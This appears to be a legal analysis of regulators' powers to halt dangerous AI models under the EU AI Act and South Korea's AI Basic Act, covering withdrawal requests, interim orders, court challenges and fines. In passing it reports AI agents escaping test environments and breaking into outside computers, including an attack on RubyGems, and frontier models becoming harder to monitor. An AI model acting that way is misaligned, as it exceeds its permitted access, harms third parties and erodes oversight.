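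A company gains the right to see the Commission's file only once the Commission issues preliminary findings. A company asked to withdraw its model may therefore have to decide whether to comply based only on the stated grounds, without seeing the test results behind them. Its lawyers would probably argue that this denies it a real hearing.

Punishing a refusal by the ordinary route would take at least about five weeks, because there are fixed periods of ten working days before a measure and 21 days before a fine. The actual time would be far longer, since this minimum excludes the evaluation, the drafting and any extensions. A separate power allows interim measures to be ordered in emergencies.

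### Models from before August 2025

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to meet their obligations, according to Springlex's *Article 111 AI systems already placed on the market*. The European Commission goes further in its answers to general questions, stating that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to those models.

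Under the first version, the Act does not apply to an older model at all before that date, so the Commission cannot use Article 93 against it. Under the second, only the provider's obligations are suspended, so the Commission might still be able to request a withdrawal under a power that does not depend on those obligations. The Commission's own answer has no legal force, but it would make the second version awkward to argue for.

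The extra time given to older models hardly matters for hosted frontier models, because companies have replaced most of the ones they were selling in mid-2025. Claude Fable 5, for example, launched in June 2026 and gets no extra time. The extra time matters more for open-weight models, because people keep downloading and modifying old ones for years.

### What the Commission has done so far

Until August 2026, the AI Office relied on persuasion, holding technical compliance dialogues with providers, most of whom had signed the Code of Practice. In its public answer on enforcement, the Office called these dialogues a "first tool of choice" that would continue after it gained its powers. When those powers took effect on 2 August, it also opened a complaint channel for companies that build on other firms' models and a tool for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission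 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. He considers the requests less simple than the title suggested. In EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a "simple request" falsely, but not for leaving it unanswered. The AI Act makes no such distinction, and providers can be fined for either under Article 101.

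More than 30 providers received the August requests. Most were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

By then, both companies had admitted that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. At a press briefing on 11 September, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told such providers to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier slightly overstated the Commission's role, since the provider withdraws the model after the Commission asks it to.

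On 9 October, the German news agency dpa reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The same day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, spoke to the scientific panel about the requests. They covered security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that some lawyers doubt whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

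In November, the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So four months after gaining its new powers, the Commission had not requested any measure under Article 93.

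Opening proceedings would not necessarily make a withdrawal more likely. Under the July regulation, proceedings are the route to a fine under Article 101, and the Commission can evaluate a model or request measures, including a recall, before opening any. It could also fine OpenAI without asking it to change a model. A withdrawal would also be a poor response to these incidents, because the agents escaped from the companies' own tests, and withdrawing a model from European customers would not make those tests safer.

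### Staff and calls for tougher enforcement

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A count that Virkkunen gave earlier, which Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports, put 40 of the Office's 140 staff on AI safety. Either figure is small next to the more than 30 providers that received requests in August. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

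Staffing limits how often the Commission can request risk mitigation under point (b), because it must first finish an evaluation. If the unit can properly test only a few models a year, it can use that power only a few times a year. The Commission can appoint independent experts to help, including members of the scientific panel, after checking their ties to the provider over at least the previous 12 months. Cornelißen notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Such tests could help the Commission decide where to look, but they would not count as an Article 92 evaluation unless the Commission made them part of one.

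In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA called on the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the latest models now have dangerous cyberattack abilities and that capable systems have already attacked European computers.

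The letter makes a stronger case for evaluations than for removing a model from the market. An evaluation would give the Commission facts it lacks, whatever it then decided to do, whereas removal needs a reason specific to the model on sale. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about computing power, test results and similar matters, since the strictest duties depend on those declarations. The Commission also relies on companies to report incidents. In September, its spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report on an attack by its agents on RubyGems, a public library of software, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires such reports for "serious incidents", but is not fully clear about how serious an incident has to be.

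## Emergency measures in EU law

Before an Article 93 request takes effect, the provider normally has at least ten working days to respond. Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation of July 2026 gives the European Commission a separate emergency power to order interim measures against a provider by decision, for example to stop it making a model available. These are temporary orders that an authority issues in urgent cases, before it has established an infringement. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission could start enforcing the rules on models.

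An interim order takes the form of a decision, so it avoids the doubt over whether a "request" is binding. But it is doubtful whether the Commission could lawfully give itself the power to issue one.

### When the Commission can issue an order

The regulation requires urgency but does not define it. Elsewhere in EU law, a case is urgent if serious damage would probably happen before the authority could finish its ordinary procedure. A case in which criminals were already using a model to attack water companies would qualify. Urgency would be harder to show for the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from tests, because the Commission has been questioning both companies about them for months and would have to explain what had become urgent.

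The urgency must come from "a risk of serious damage to health, safety requirements, or other grounds" of public interest that the AI Act covers. The wording is odd because requirements and grounds cannot be damaged. It closely resembles Article 18(3) of the 2019 market surveillance regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024), which lists health or safety requirements and other public-interest grounds as reasons for skipping a hearing. The drafters seem to have reused that wording without adjusting it. A court would probably read the AI Act's phrase as serious damage to health, safety or another interest that the Act protects, such as fundamental rights.

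On that reading, the threshold is lower than in EU competition law, where the damage must be irreparable as well as serious. The Commission can act before harm happens, whether or not the model belongs to the systemic-risk class.

The order also requires a "prima facie finding of an infringement" of the AI Act, meaning evidence that at first sight shows a breach. Competition law has the same test. In *La Cinq SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1992), a French television channel challenged the Commission's refusal to grant it interim measures. The Court of First Instance held that the Commission had applied too strict a test by requiring a clear and flagrant infringement. Under the AI Act, internal test results showing that a provider knew of a serious flaw and ignored it would probably be enough for a prima facie finding.

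The Commission can issue interim orders only "before opening proceedings" that may lead to a fine. Competition law and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, have no such cut-off. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, called the limit arbitrary, because investigations of complex models take a long time and a serious danger may appear halfway through, but the Commission kept it. If the Commission opens the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg reported in December, it may lose this power over the conduct in those cases. It could argue that "before" means "even before", but no other provision gives it the power afterwards.

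The regulation sets no maximum duration for an order and leaves unclear whether an order lapses when proceedings open. The more sensible reading is that it continues, because otherwise the Commission would have to lift the protection to pursue the case.

### A dangerous model whose provider has broken no rule

Article 5(3) does not cover a model whose provider has complied with the whole AI Act, however dangerous the model is. This gap is fairly narrow for the most capable models, because any breach of the Act counts, and a provider that knowingly leaves a dangerous systemic-risk model unchanged has probably breached Article 55.

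The gap is wider for a model outside the systemic-risk class, because its provider has no duty to look for large-scale dangers. It is also wide for older models whose providers have until August 2027 to comply.

A court would very likely require the infringement to be connected to the danger, although Article 5(3) does not expressly require the infringement to have caused it. An order must be proportionate. If the Commission relied on an unrelated breach, such as a missing summary of the training data, the proportionate response would be to demand the summary.

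If the provider of a dangerous model has broken no rule, the Commission would have to rely on its ordinary power under Article 93, which on its most natural reading does not require a breach and is therefore broader than the emergency power. It could also be just as quick, because the exception for urgent cases in the hearing rules would let the Commission request a withdrawal overnight.

### The objection to the legal basis

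When the Commission consulted on the draft in spring 2026, CCIA Europe, the technology industry association, asked it to delete Article 5(3). The core of its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An implementing regulation cannot go beyond the powers in the law it implements.
2. The AI Act and the market surveillance regulation grant interim powers only over AI systems.
3. Article 5(3) grants interim powers over general-purpose AI models.
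4. Therefore Article 5(3) exceeds the AI Act.

Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a law can empower the Commission to set uniform conditions for implementing it. In a 2014 case about EURES, an EU job-placement network, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may add detail if this serves the law's general aims and is necessary or appropriate to implement it, but may not amend or supplement the law, even on minor points. In 2012, the Court had annulled rules on sea-border patrols, partly because powers that seriously interfere with fundamental rights need a decision by the legislature. A provider could also cite that judgment, because taking a company's main product off the market interferes with its freedom to conduct a business.

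Good evidence also supports the premise that interim powers cover only systems. The market surveillance regulation gives authorities powers over "products". In July 2026, the EU legislature gave the AI Office those powers over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and let it impose daily penalties for noncompliance (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a copy of the amending law). It did this twelve days before the Commission adopted the procedural regulation, and added nothing similar for models. The omission looks meaningful because the legislature has expressly included interim powers in competition law and the Digital Services Act.

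But CCIA Europe does not mention Article 93, which already lets the Commission request the withdrawal of a model. Although the Act does not call this an interim power, it can have the same effect as one.

The association's separate complaint, that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard, is weaker. Article 94 of the AI Act grants that right, and an implementing regulation cannot remove it by omitting it. If the Commission acts first and hears the provider afterwards, it must also review the order promptly. Every interim order requires urgency, so the Commission may be inclined to skip the prior hearing every time. It should not do so automatically, since an urgent order can still leave time for one.

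### The case for the power

The Commission's best defence is that if it can request a permanent withdrawal under Article 93 and fine a provider for refusing, it can also order a temporary stop, which is less intrusive and subject to conditions in Article 5(3) that Article 93 lacks. On this view, the regulation only sets out how to use an existing power in urgent cases. The Commission can also cite Article 101(6) of the Act, which requires it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order that contains the danger until those proceedings begin is arguably one of these arrangements.

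This is a strained reading of Article 101(6), because Article 5(3) applies only before proceedings begin. The regulation names Articles 92(6) and 101(6) as its legal basis, but not Article 93, and its recitals do not mention interim measures. EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for its acts, though brief reasons are usually enough for general rules. The recitals give none for the regulation's most intrusive power, which makes it harder to present that power as a detail of Article 93.

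An older case helps the Commission more. Camera Care, a British retailer, wanted the Commission to make the camera manufacturer Hasselblad resume supplies while it investigated. The competition regulation of the time did not mention interim measures, but the European Court of Justice found in 1980 that the Commission could order them. When a member of the British parliament asked whether the Commission was extending its powers, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said it was not, because the regulation already included the power to take interim measures that were "indispensable" to the Commission's work (Hansard, 1980).

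The Commission could argue that the AI Act contains a similar implied power. But an implied power has to be indispensable, and that is harder to show because the Commission can already act overnight under Article 93.

If Article 5(3) is an independent power, CCIA Europe has the better argument. A court might still uphold the provision, because EU courts try to interpret implementing regulations consistently with higher-ranking law. The court could treat an interim order as an urgent Article 93 request with extra conditions. No court has yet ruled on the question.

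### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission changed other parts of the regulation after the consultation but left the interim power almost unchanged. The draft had the same conditions of urgency, serious damage and a prima facie infringement, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. CCIA Europe had asked the Commission at least to repeat the right to be heard and to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk, but the Commission did neither.

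Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the power, but the final wording does not include the changes he wanted either. He asked for the cut-off to be removed and for confirmation that the power covers models already in use.

Providers gained more from changes to the ordinary procedure. The draft gave them at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings and let the Commission reopen closed cases "at any time", according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The final version gives them at least 21 days and drops "at any time", although the Commission can still reopen closed cases.

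### An order without its own fine

Article 101(1) of the AI Act does not let the Commission fine a provider for breaching an interim order. The Commission cannot add this ground through an implementing regulation, because a penalty needs a clear basis in the law itself. In competition law and the Digital Services Act, the legislature made such a breach a separate ground for a fine.

A recital cannot widen a list of offences, so *Recital 169* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, offers no way round this. The recital refers to fines for failing to comply with measures that the Commission requests "in accordance with this Regulation", without mentioning Article 93.

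A provider that ignored an interim order would be breaking the law, but the Commission could fine it only for the underlying infringement, though it could take the defiance into account when setting the amount. If there turned out to be no underlying infringement, the Commission might be unable to fine the provider at all. Nor could it have the model switched off by force, because under the TFEU only decisions that impose a payment are directly enforceable in national courts. The Commission also has no clear power to impose daily penalties on model providers, a gap that Uuk asked it to close.

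The Commission can largely solve the problem by issuing an Article 93 request in the same terms alongside the interim order, or by basing a single decision on both provisions. Refusal would then be an offence under Article 101(1)(c). A cautious legal service would probably recommend this anyway, because the Article 93 request might remain valid if a court struck down Article 5(3).

### Asking the EU courts to suspend an order

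A provider can challenge an interim order before the General Court, the EU court that hears companies' cases against the Commission. The provider has two months from notification, plus a fixed ten days that the court's rules add for distance. In the same case, it can argue that Article 5(3) is unlawful, even though the time limit for challenging the regulation directly has passed.

Challenging a measure in court does not suspend it, but the court may suspend it if the circumstances require, as the European Court of Justice explained in *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of The European Communities* (1981). To have the order suspended, the provider must file a separate application and show a serious legal argument, a risk of serious and irreparable damage before the final judgment, and a balance of interests in its favour.

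The dispute over the legal basis should easily give a company a serious argument. Proving irreparable damage is harder, because EU courts usually treat financial loss as reparable. A company that sells many models worldwide would struggle to show that being unable to sell one in Europe for a few months would cause such damage, whereas a start-up with a single model might face bankruptcy.

The balance of interests would probably favour the Commission if the danger were real. In 1996, during the crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease"), the Court of Justice refused to suspend the EU's ban on exports of British beef. It accepted that the ban was causing economic damage but gave priority to public health, even though the evidence of danger was incomplete in that case too.

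Even so, a provider can sometimes win a short suspension before the Commission has replied to its application. The president of the Court of First Instance granted one in *IMS Health Inc. v Commission of the European Communities* (2001). The Commission had ordered IMS Health, which sold data on drug sales, to license its way of dividing Germany into sales areas. The president suspended that decision until he could rule on the company's application. For a dangerous model, even a suspension of a few weeks could defeat the purpose of the order.

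### An emergency step by step

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027, three European water companies report that intruders used a hosted AI model to help shut down their pumps. The model has an American provider and is in the systemic-risk class. On Tuesday, a whistleblower sends the Commission internal test results from November, which show that the provider knew its safeguards missed such attacks and did nothing.

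By Wednesday, the Commission could have everything Article 5(3) requires, because the attacks are continuing, pumps have failed, and the tests point to a breach of Article 55. The Commission does not need an alert from the scientific panel or an evaluation of the model. If it gives the provider the normal ten working days from Wednesday, the period ends on 27 January and an order can follow the next day. If it decides the attacks leave no time for a hearing, it can issue the order that Wednesday, effective when the provider receives it.

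| Step | Legal time limit |
|---|---|
| Provider reports the incident | "Without undue delay" under the Act |
| Scientific panel sends an alert (optional) | None |
| Commission requests information (optional) | The Commission sets the deadline |
| AI Office evaluates the model (optional) | The Commission sets the deadline for access; none for the evaluation |
| Commission hears the provider before the order | At least ten working days, unless urgency makes this impossible |
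| Commission issues the order | None |
| Provider complies | The order sets the deadline |
| Commission hears the provider afterwards and reviews the order, if it acted without a hearing | "As soon as possible" for the hearing; "promptly" for the review |
| Provider challenges the order in court | Two months, plus ten days |
| Court decides whether to suspend the order | None |
| Commission opens proceedings | None |
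| Provider answers preliminary findings | At least 21 days |

The law would therefore let the Commission stop the model within three days of the first reports, but would not require it to act. The Commission also has no fixed deadline for opening proceedings after it issues an order, so a temporary measure could last a long time.

The Commission's record in competition cases suggests that it would not move this fast. Vesterdorf (2019), a former president of the General Court, points out in *Revival of Commission Interim Measures?* that the Commission issued no interim measures in such cases between 2001 and 2019. In October 2019 it imposed them on the chipmaker Broadcom, almost four months after sending the company its objections. An attack on water supplies would create far more pressure to act than a dispute over chip contracts, but officials would still have to draft a decision that could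 withstand a court challenge.

The Commission is not known to have used Article 5(3). Its spokesperson's statement of 4 December 2026 rules out an order against OpenAI or Anthropic up to that date. An order against another provider could in principle have gone unnoticed, because the regulation does not require the Commission to publish such orders.

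## Korea's orders to stop or correct a violation

Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act lets the Minister of Science and ICT investigate AI companies and order them to stop or correct a violation. The Act has no counterpart to the EU's interim measures, so the minister would have to use Article 40 to halt a frontier model under it. The official English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) places the article among the supplementary provisions, under the title "Fact-finding investigations". No title in that list mentions suspending, withdrawing or recalling an AI system, or acting in an emergency.

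### From a complaint to an order

MSIT can open an investigation when it learns of an actual or suspected violation, or receives a report or complaint about one, according to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), a briefing the law firm published four days after the vote. The violation must concern one of three groups of duties: labelling what AI produces, the safety of systems trained with very large amounts of computation, or the safety and reliability of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and hiring. A report is only one of several possible grounds, so Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* is wrong to say that the government can investigate unlabelled content only after someone reports it.

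MSIT then demands documents and other material from the company or sends officials to investigate. If necessary, the officials can enter its offices and examine its books, records and equipment. Korea's general law on administrative investigations sets most of the procedure and normally requires written notice seven days before an inspection, unless a warning would let the company destroy evidence.

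If the investigation shows that the company has broken the Act, the minister can order the measures needed to stop or correct the violation under Article 40(3). Korea's Administrative Procedures Act generally requires the authority to announce such an order in advance and give the company at least ten days to comment, except when urgent action is needed to protect public safety.

An ordinary case would therefore take at least 17 days, plus the time for the investigation itself. In an emergency MSIT could drop both waiting periods and finish within days, but it would still have to establish a violation first, which is difficult if a foreign laboratory holds the evidence. The European Commission needs only evidence that at first sight shows a breach to order interim measures.

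Only an "AI business operator" can receive an order. The term covers companies that develop and provide AI, and companies that use someone else's AI to provide products or services. It is less clear whether it covers a business that only uses AI in its own work. MSIT's guidelines treat such a business as a "user", whom the Act protects. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the example of a company that screens job applicants with software it has bought. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks the Act's wording suggests that such a company is an operator. The guidelines do not bind the courts. If MSIT's reading is right, Article 40 does not reach a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it for its own purposes, whatever the model can do.

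### A violation or a danger

Some law-firm summaries describe a much stronger power. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says MSIT can suspend any service that "poses a threat to safety". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says the minister can issue suspension or corrective orders "where necessary". If Cooley were right, MSIT could take a dangerous model off the market without having to show a violation.

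The Act does not support that reading, because the minister can issue an order only after finding that the operator has broken the Act, and the order is directed at the violation. Danger is not a condition for an order, or even for an investigation. Park treats the orders as a consequence of non-compliance, citing the third paragraph. Shin & Kim's 2024 briefing describes "cease and desist or corrective orders following an investigation", and Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, a legal column for start-ups, also presents the orders as a response to a breach. The word "suspension" has probably contributed to the mistake, since in English it usually refers to suspending a service, not a violation.

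Cooley's version causes no problem when supplying the service is itself the violation. Suppose a company sells a fully automated hiring system, which MSIT's guidelines count as high-impact, without the human oversight that Article 34 requires. The company can end the violation by adding the oversight or by ceasing to supply the system, so MSIT could reasonably order it to stop supply until it adds the oversight. But the order would rest on the missing oversight. MSIT could not issue it against a hiring system that had every required safeguard, even if that system turned out to do serious harm.

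MSIT therefore cannot suspend a model merely because it is dangerous. The one serious counterargument is that leaving a model dangerous may itself break the Act, depending on what Article 32 requires.

### The safety duties in Article 32

Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training computation reaches a level set by decree. In Park's translation, the operator must "ensure the safety" of such a system through "identification, assessment, and mitigation of risks throughout the entire AI lifecycle" and by setting up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents involving AI. The operator must also submit the results to the minister.

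A developer worried about cyberattacks, for example, would list the ways people could misuse its system, test how much the system could help them, add safeguards, and test again. The duty lasts for the entire lifecycle, so it continues after release. If users find a way past the safeguards in the sixth month after release, the developer must assess and mitigate the new risk, which its arrangements for safety accidents should have detected.

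When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model met all three of the decree's conditions: 10^26 FLOPs of training computation, cutting-edge technology, and broad and serious risks. Park is less certain. He cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, of 5 × 10^26 FLOPs for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in 2025. Both would exceed the computation threshold, though Park calls such figures speculative. Companies seldom publish their training computation, so MSIT can't just look it up. It could demand the records, but it would need some reason to suspect the company of evading Article 32.

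MSIT's guidelines place these duties on the company that develops the system, not on resellers. This makes sense because only the developer can do most of the testing, but an order under Article 32 must therefore go to the developer, which is a foreign company for nearly every frontier model.

The Act leaves the details to a notice that the minister must issue, which was still a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the duties took effect. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a submission from a trade association of software companies, asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the revision of the Act was finished. MSIT had published a guideline on the safety duties in January, but Park finds its obligations broad and ambiguous. Even without a notice, a developer that had assessed nothing would clearly be in breach, but officials would find it much harder to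 prove that an assessment was inadequate while no binding text sets out what an adequate one contains.

The argument that MSIT has power over dangerous models depends on how "mitigation" is read. If the duty to mitigate is a duty to make the system acceptably safe, then the developer of a system that remains dangerous has violated Article 32, and MSIT can order the violation to stop. The article's title, "Obligation to ensure AI safety", and the stated purpose of the measures both support this reading.

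Article 32 is better read as requiring a developer to make a serious and continuing effort to mitigate risk, not to achieve a safe result, though no court seems to have ruled on the question. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, and a developer can greatly reduce a risk without removing it. The article sets no level of risk above which a company has failed in this duty or supply is forbidden. Korean courts also strictly interpret provisions that authorities use to impose burdens, and an order to shut down a company's main product is a heavy burden.

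### A developer that skipped its risk assessment

Suppose an American company releases a chatbot in Korea that was trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOPs and meets the other two conditions. A former employee complains to MSIT that the company never tested whether the chatbot could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

The complaint gives MSIT grounds to investigate, and it demands the company's risk assessment. The company has none. It also submitted no results to the minister, which is a second breach of Article 32. Officials inspect the company's Seoul office, confirm that no assessment exists, and record both violations, so the minister can now order the company to stop or correct them.

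The obvious order would require the company to carry out the assessment by a certain date, mitigate the risks it finds, and submit the results. Whether MSIT could also order the chatbot switched off in the meantime is open to argument. The company broke the law by not doing the assessment, and it can correct that by doing it. Article 32 does not make the assessment a condition of supply, so the company would argue that keeping the chatbot online was not the violation.

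MSIT would reply that it may order whatever is necessary, and that a measure does not really correct the violation if it leaves millions of people using an untested system for three months. The ministry could easily defend a temporary stop as proportionate if attackers were already using the chatbot against hospitals. But if the only evidence was an empty file, a court would probably expect the ministry to begin by setting a deadline.

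Even a successful suspension might not last. The violation would end once the company had done the assessment, mitigated the risks it found and submitted the results. If the company had taken the mitigation seriously, the ministry would then have to let the chatbot return, even if the assessment had shown it to be more dangerous than anyone had thought.

### A developer that did everything required

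Suppose a second company tests its system thoroughly, adds safeguards, sets up a team to handle accidents and submits everything on time. The following spring, criminals combine several harmless-looking requests in a way no tester had considered, and use the answers to break into a water company's control system.

MSIT can probably open an investigation, because an attack of this kind gives some reason to suspect a flaw in the assessment. It can read the company's files and question its staff. If these show that the company met its duties, the investigation ends. The minister then has no violation to order anyone to stop, so the system stays on sale unless the company withdraws it. The European Commission would be better placed to act, since Article 93 of the EU AI Act, on its most natural reading, does not require a breach.

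The company's position weakens with every day after the attack, because it now knows of a risk and still has a duty to identify, assess and mitigate risks. If it did nothing for a month, MSIT could find a new violation and order a remedy. But it would be complying if it investigated at once and trained a better filter, even if the filter stopped only half of the attacks. The hardest case is a danger with no good mitigation. A company that had tried everything short of withdrawal could say it had done what Article 32 requires, and MSIT would have to argue that the law required withdrawal as a mitigation. That argument might succeed, but MSIT would be making it for the first time, during an emergency.

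Article 34, on high-impact AI, may offer a way around the problem. According to Park, MSIT's guideline on the article's duties includes a means of detecting errors and a kill switch, so a developer that had built neither might be in violation before any accident. However, MSIT has said that few uses apart from highly automated self-driving cars currently count as high-impact. The decree also exempts such cars, nuclear power facilities and digital medical products from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws of their own sectors. The guidelines do not settle whether a general-purpose model counts as high-impact when a customer uses it for a high-impact purpose.

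### The fine

Article 43 sets a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to comply with an order under Article 40, appoint a domestic representative, or tell users in advance that a product runs on AI.

A breach of Article 32 is not on the list of violations that can be fined. A developer that skipped its assessment could be fined only if it then ignored the order to correct the violation. Refusing an inspection is not on the list either, although Cooley includes it. That omission matters less for a frontier developer, because Article 32 requires it to submit its results anyway. If it submits nothing, MSIT can treat that as a violation, order the company to submit the results, and fine it if it still refuses.

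Foreign companies with yearly revenue of 1 trillion won or more are among those that must appoint a representative. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.003% of yearly revenue. The EU can fine a provider that refuses a requested measure up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, a thousand times as large a share. Korea's Act also has no daily penalty. MSIT could issue a second order and impose a second fine, but a developer earning billions could treat these fines as a small cost of doing business. The developer could also object to a fine within 60 days, in which case the fine lapses and a court decides the matter afresh.

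An order can still be useful despite the size of the fine. Many companies, particularly those that sell to banks and government agencies, obey orders because disobeying would hurt their business. An official finding that a company broke a safety law would also help anyone who later sued it for damages. But these pressures work best on companies that want to stay in Korea.

### The grace period

MSIT has largely chosen not to use its powers for now. Descriptions of the grace period differ because the ministry decided on it in stages. When it published the draft decree in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least a year "for administrative fines", but not for investigations. Two weeks earlier, however, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had told a parliamentary committee that start-ups felt great pressure over investigations and that he was considering a grace period for those too, Asia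 Economy reported. By the day before the Act took effect, the ministry had decided to include investigations.

The grace period therefore covers both. Shin & Kim list corrective orders alongside investigations. This also follows from Article 40, because an order requires a finding, which in turn requires an investigation. Cooley's account is incomplete because it mentions only fines.

During the grace period, MSIT will still investigate serious accidents where there have been "fatalities, human rights violations or national damage", according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. "National damage" is the most useful category for frontier AI, because it could presumably cover an attack that cut power to a city without killing anyone. But all three examples are harms that have already happened, so a model that could help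 to build a biological weapon but has not yet done so does not obviously qualify, however good the evidence. MSIT is therefore unlikely to use Article 40 to prevent a first disaster while the grace period lasts.

It is also unclear whether the exception lifts the pause on fines. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, says both investigations and fines are deferred "except in exceptional cases", while Digital Today and Park mention the exception only for investigations. If fines remain deferred even after a fatal accident, a company could ignore the order that followed without being fined.

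The grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027. It is a ministry policy and did not change the Act, so the duties have applied since January 2026, and MSIT could investigate a breach that continues after the period ends. In principle, MSIT could also abandon the policy early. Korean administrative law protects people who have relied on an official assurance, and a company investigated during the grace period would raise that defence. However, a strong public interest overrides this protection, and protecting people from a dangerous model would qualify.

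MSIT is not known to have issued any order under Article 40. It has had little occasion to do so, because investigations are limited to exceptional cases and the government found no system that met the frontier conditions in January. An order against a small company over unlabelled images could have gone unnoticed, but one against a well-known frontier developer would almost certainly have made the news.

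### Criticism of the Act and MSIT's defence

MSIT had Article 40 added to the bill late, at a subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024, and the subcommittee dealt with it in a day, according to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*, which reported concerns about haste. Five weeks later the National Assembly passed the Act by 260 votes to one. Park reports that the chairman of the legislation committee had conceded that parts of it might be unfinished, but wanted it passed first and amended afterwards.

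Businesses have objected mainly to the investigations. Asia Economy reported in April 2025 that they feared a single investigation could cripple a start-up, and that the government replied that it might add exceptions by decree. Hwang Jeonga, a Democratic Party member of parliament, proposed delaying enforcement by three years, and later called for looser provisions on investigations and fines. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticized broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers".

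The worry about start-ups is reasonable for the labelling rules, which apply to very small companies. It barely applies to Article 32, because no start-up can afford to train a system with 10^26 FLOPs. The government could spare small companies and still investigate frontier developers, but the grace period gives both the same relief.

Lawyers have concentrated on the drafting. Choi Kyoungjin, a professor at Gachon University, said of the definition of high-impact AI, "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation" (Financial News, 2026). For frontier models, Park wants the government to reconsider the computation threshold, because a model's abilities now also depend on how much computation it uses while answering. That would be an improvement, since a threshold that counts only training can miss a system that becomes dangerous when it uses more computation to answer.

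Civil society groups disagree with industry. Minbyun, an association of lawyers, and three allied organisations campaigned unsuccessfully for bans on some uses of AI, like those in the EU. The day after the Act took effect, they said the Act ignored safety and human rights. Korea's National Human Rights Commission had earlier urged caution about any postponement.

MSIT answers its industry critics with what it calls "minimum regulation". It presents the Act as a precaution against future risks, wrote the decree and guidelines to narrow its scope, and runs a help desk for companies unsure of their duties. Park says this narrowing hardly affected the frontier rules, because they apply to so few developers. The policy is a defensible way to introduce a new law to thousands of companies that had never dealt with one. But it does less to justify leaving the frontier duties without a binding notice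 for more than half a year, since a handful of large companies needed only to know what they had to submit.

### The 2026 review

In late March, two months after the Act took effect, MSIT set up a 50-person study group to reconsider it, with separate panels for academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. A smaller group began turning the panels' conclusions into draft articles in September, according to ZDNet Korea, and the ministry planned to pursue the changes in the fourth quarter. Where the panels disagree sharply, the drafters may write two versions of an article and leave the choice until later. They are also looking at AI agents, AI in robots and other machines, and amendment bills already before the National Assembly.

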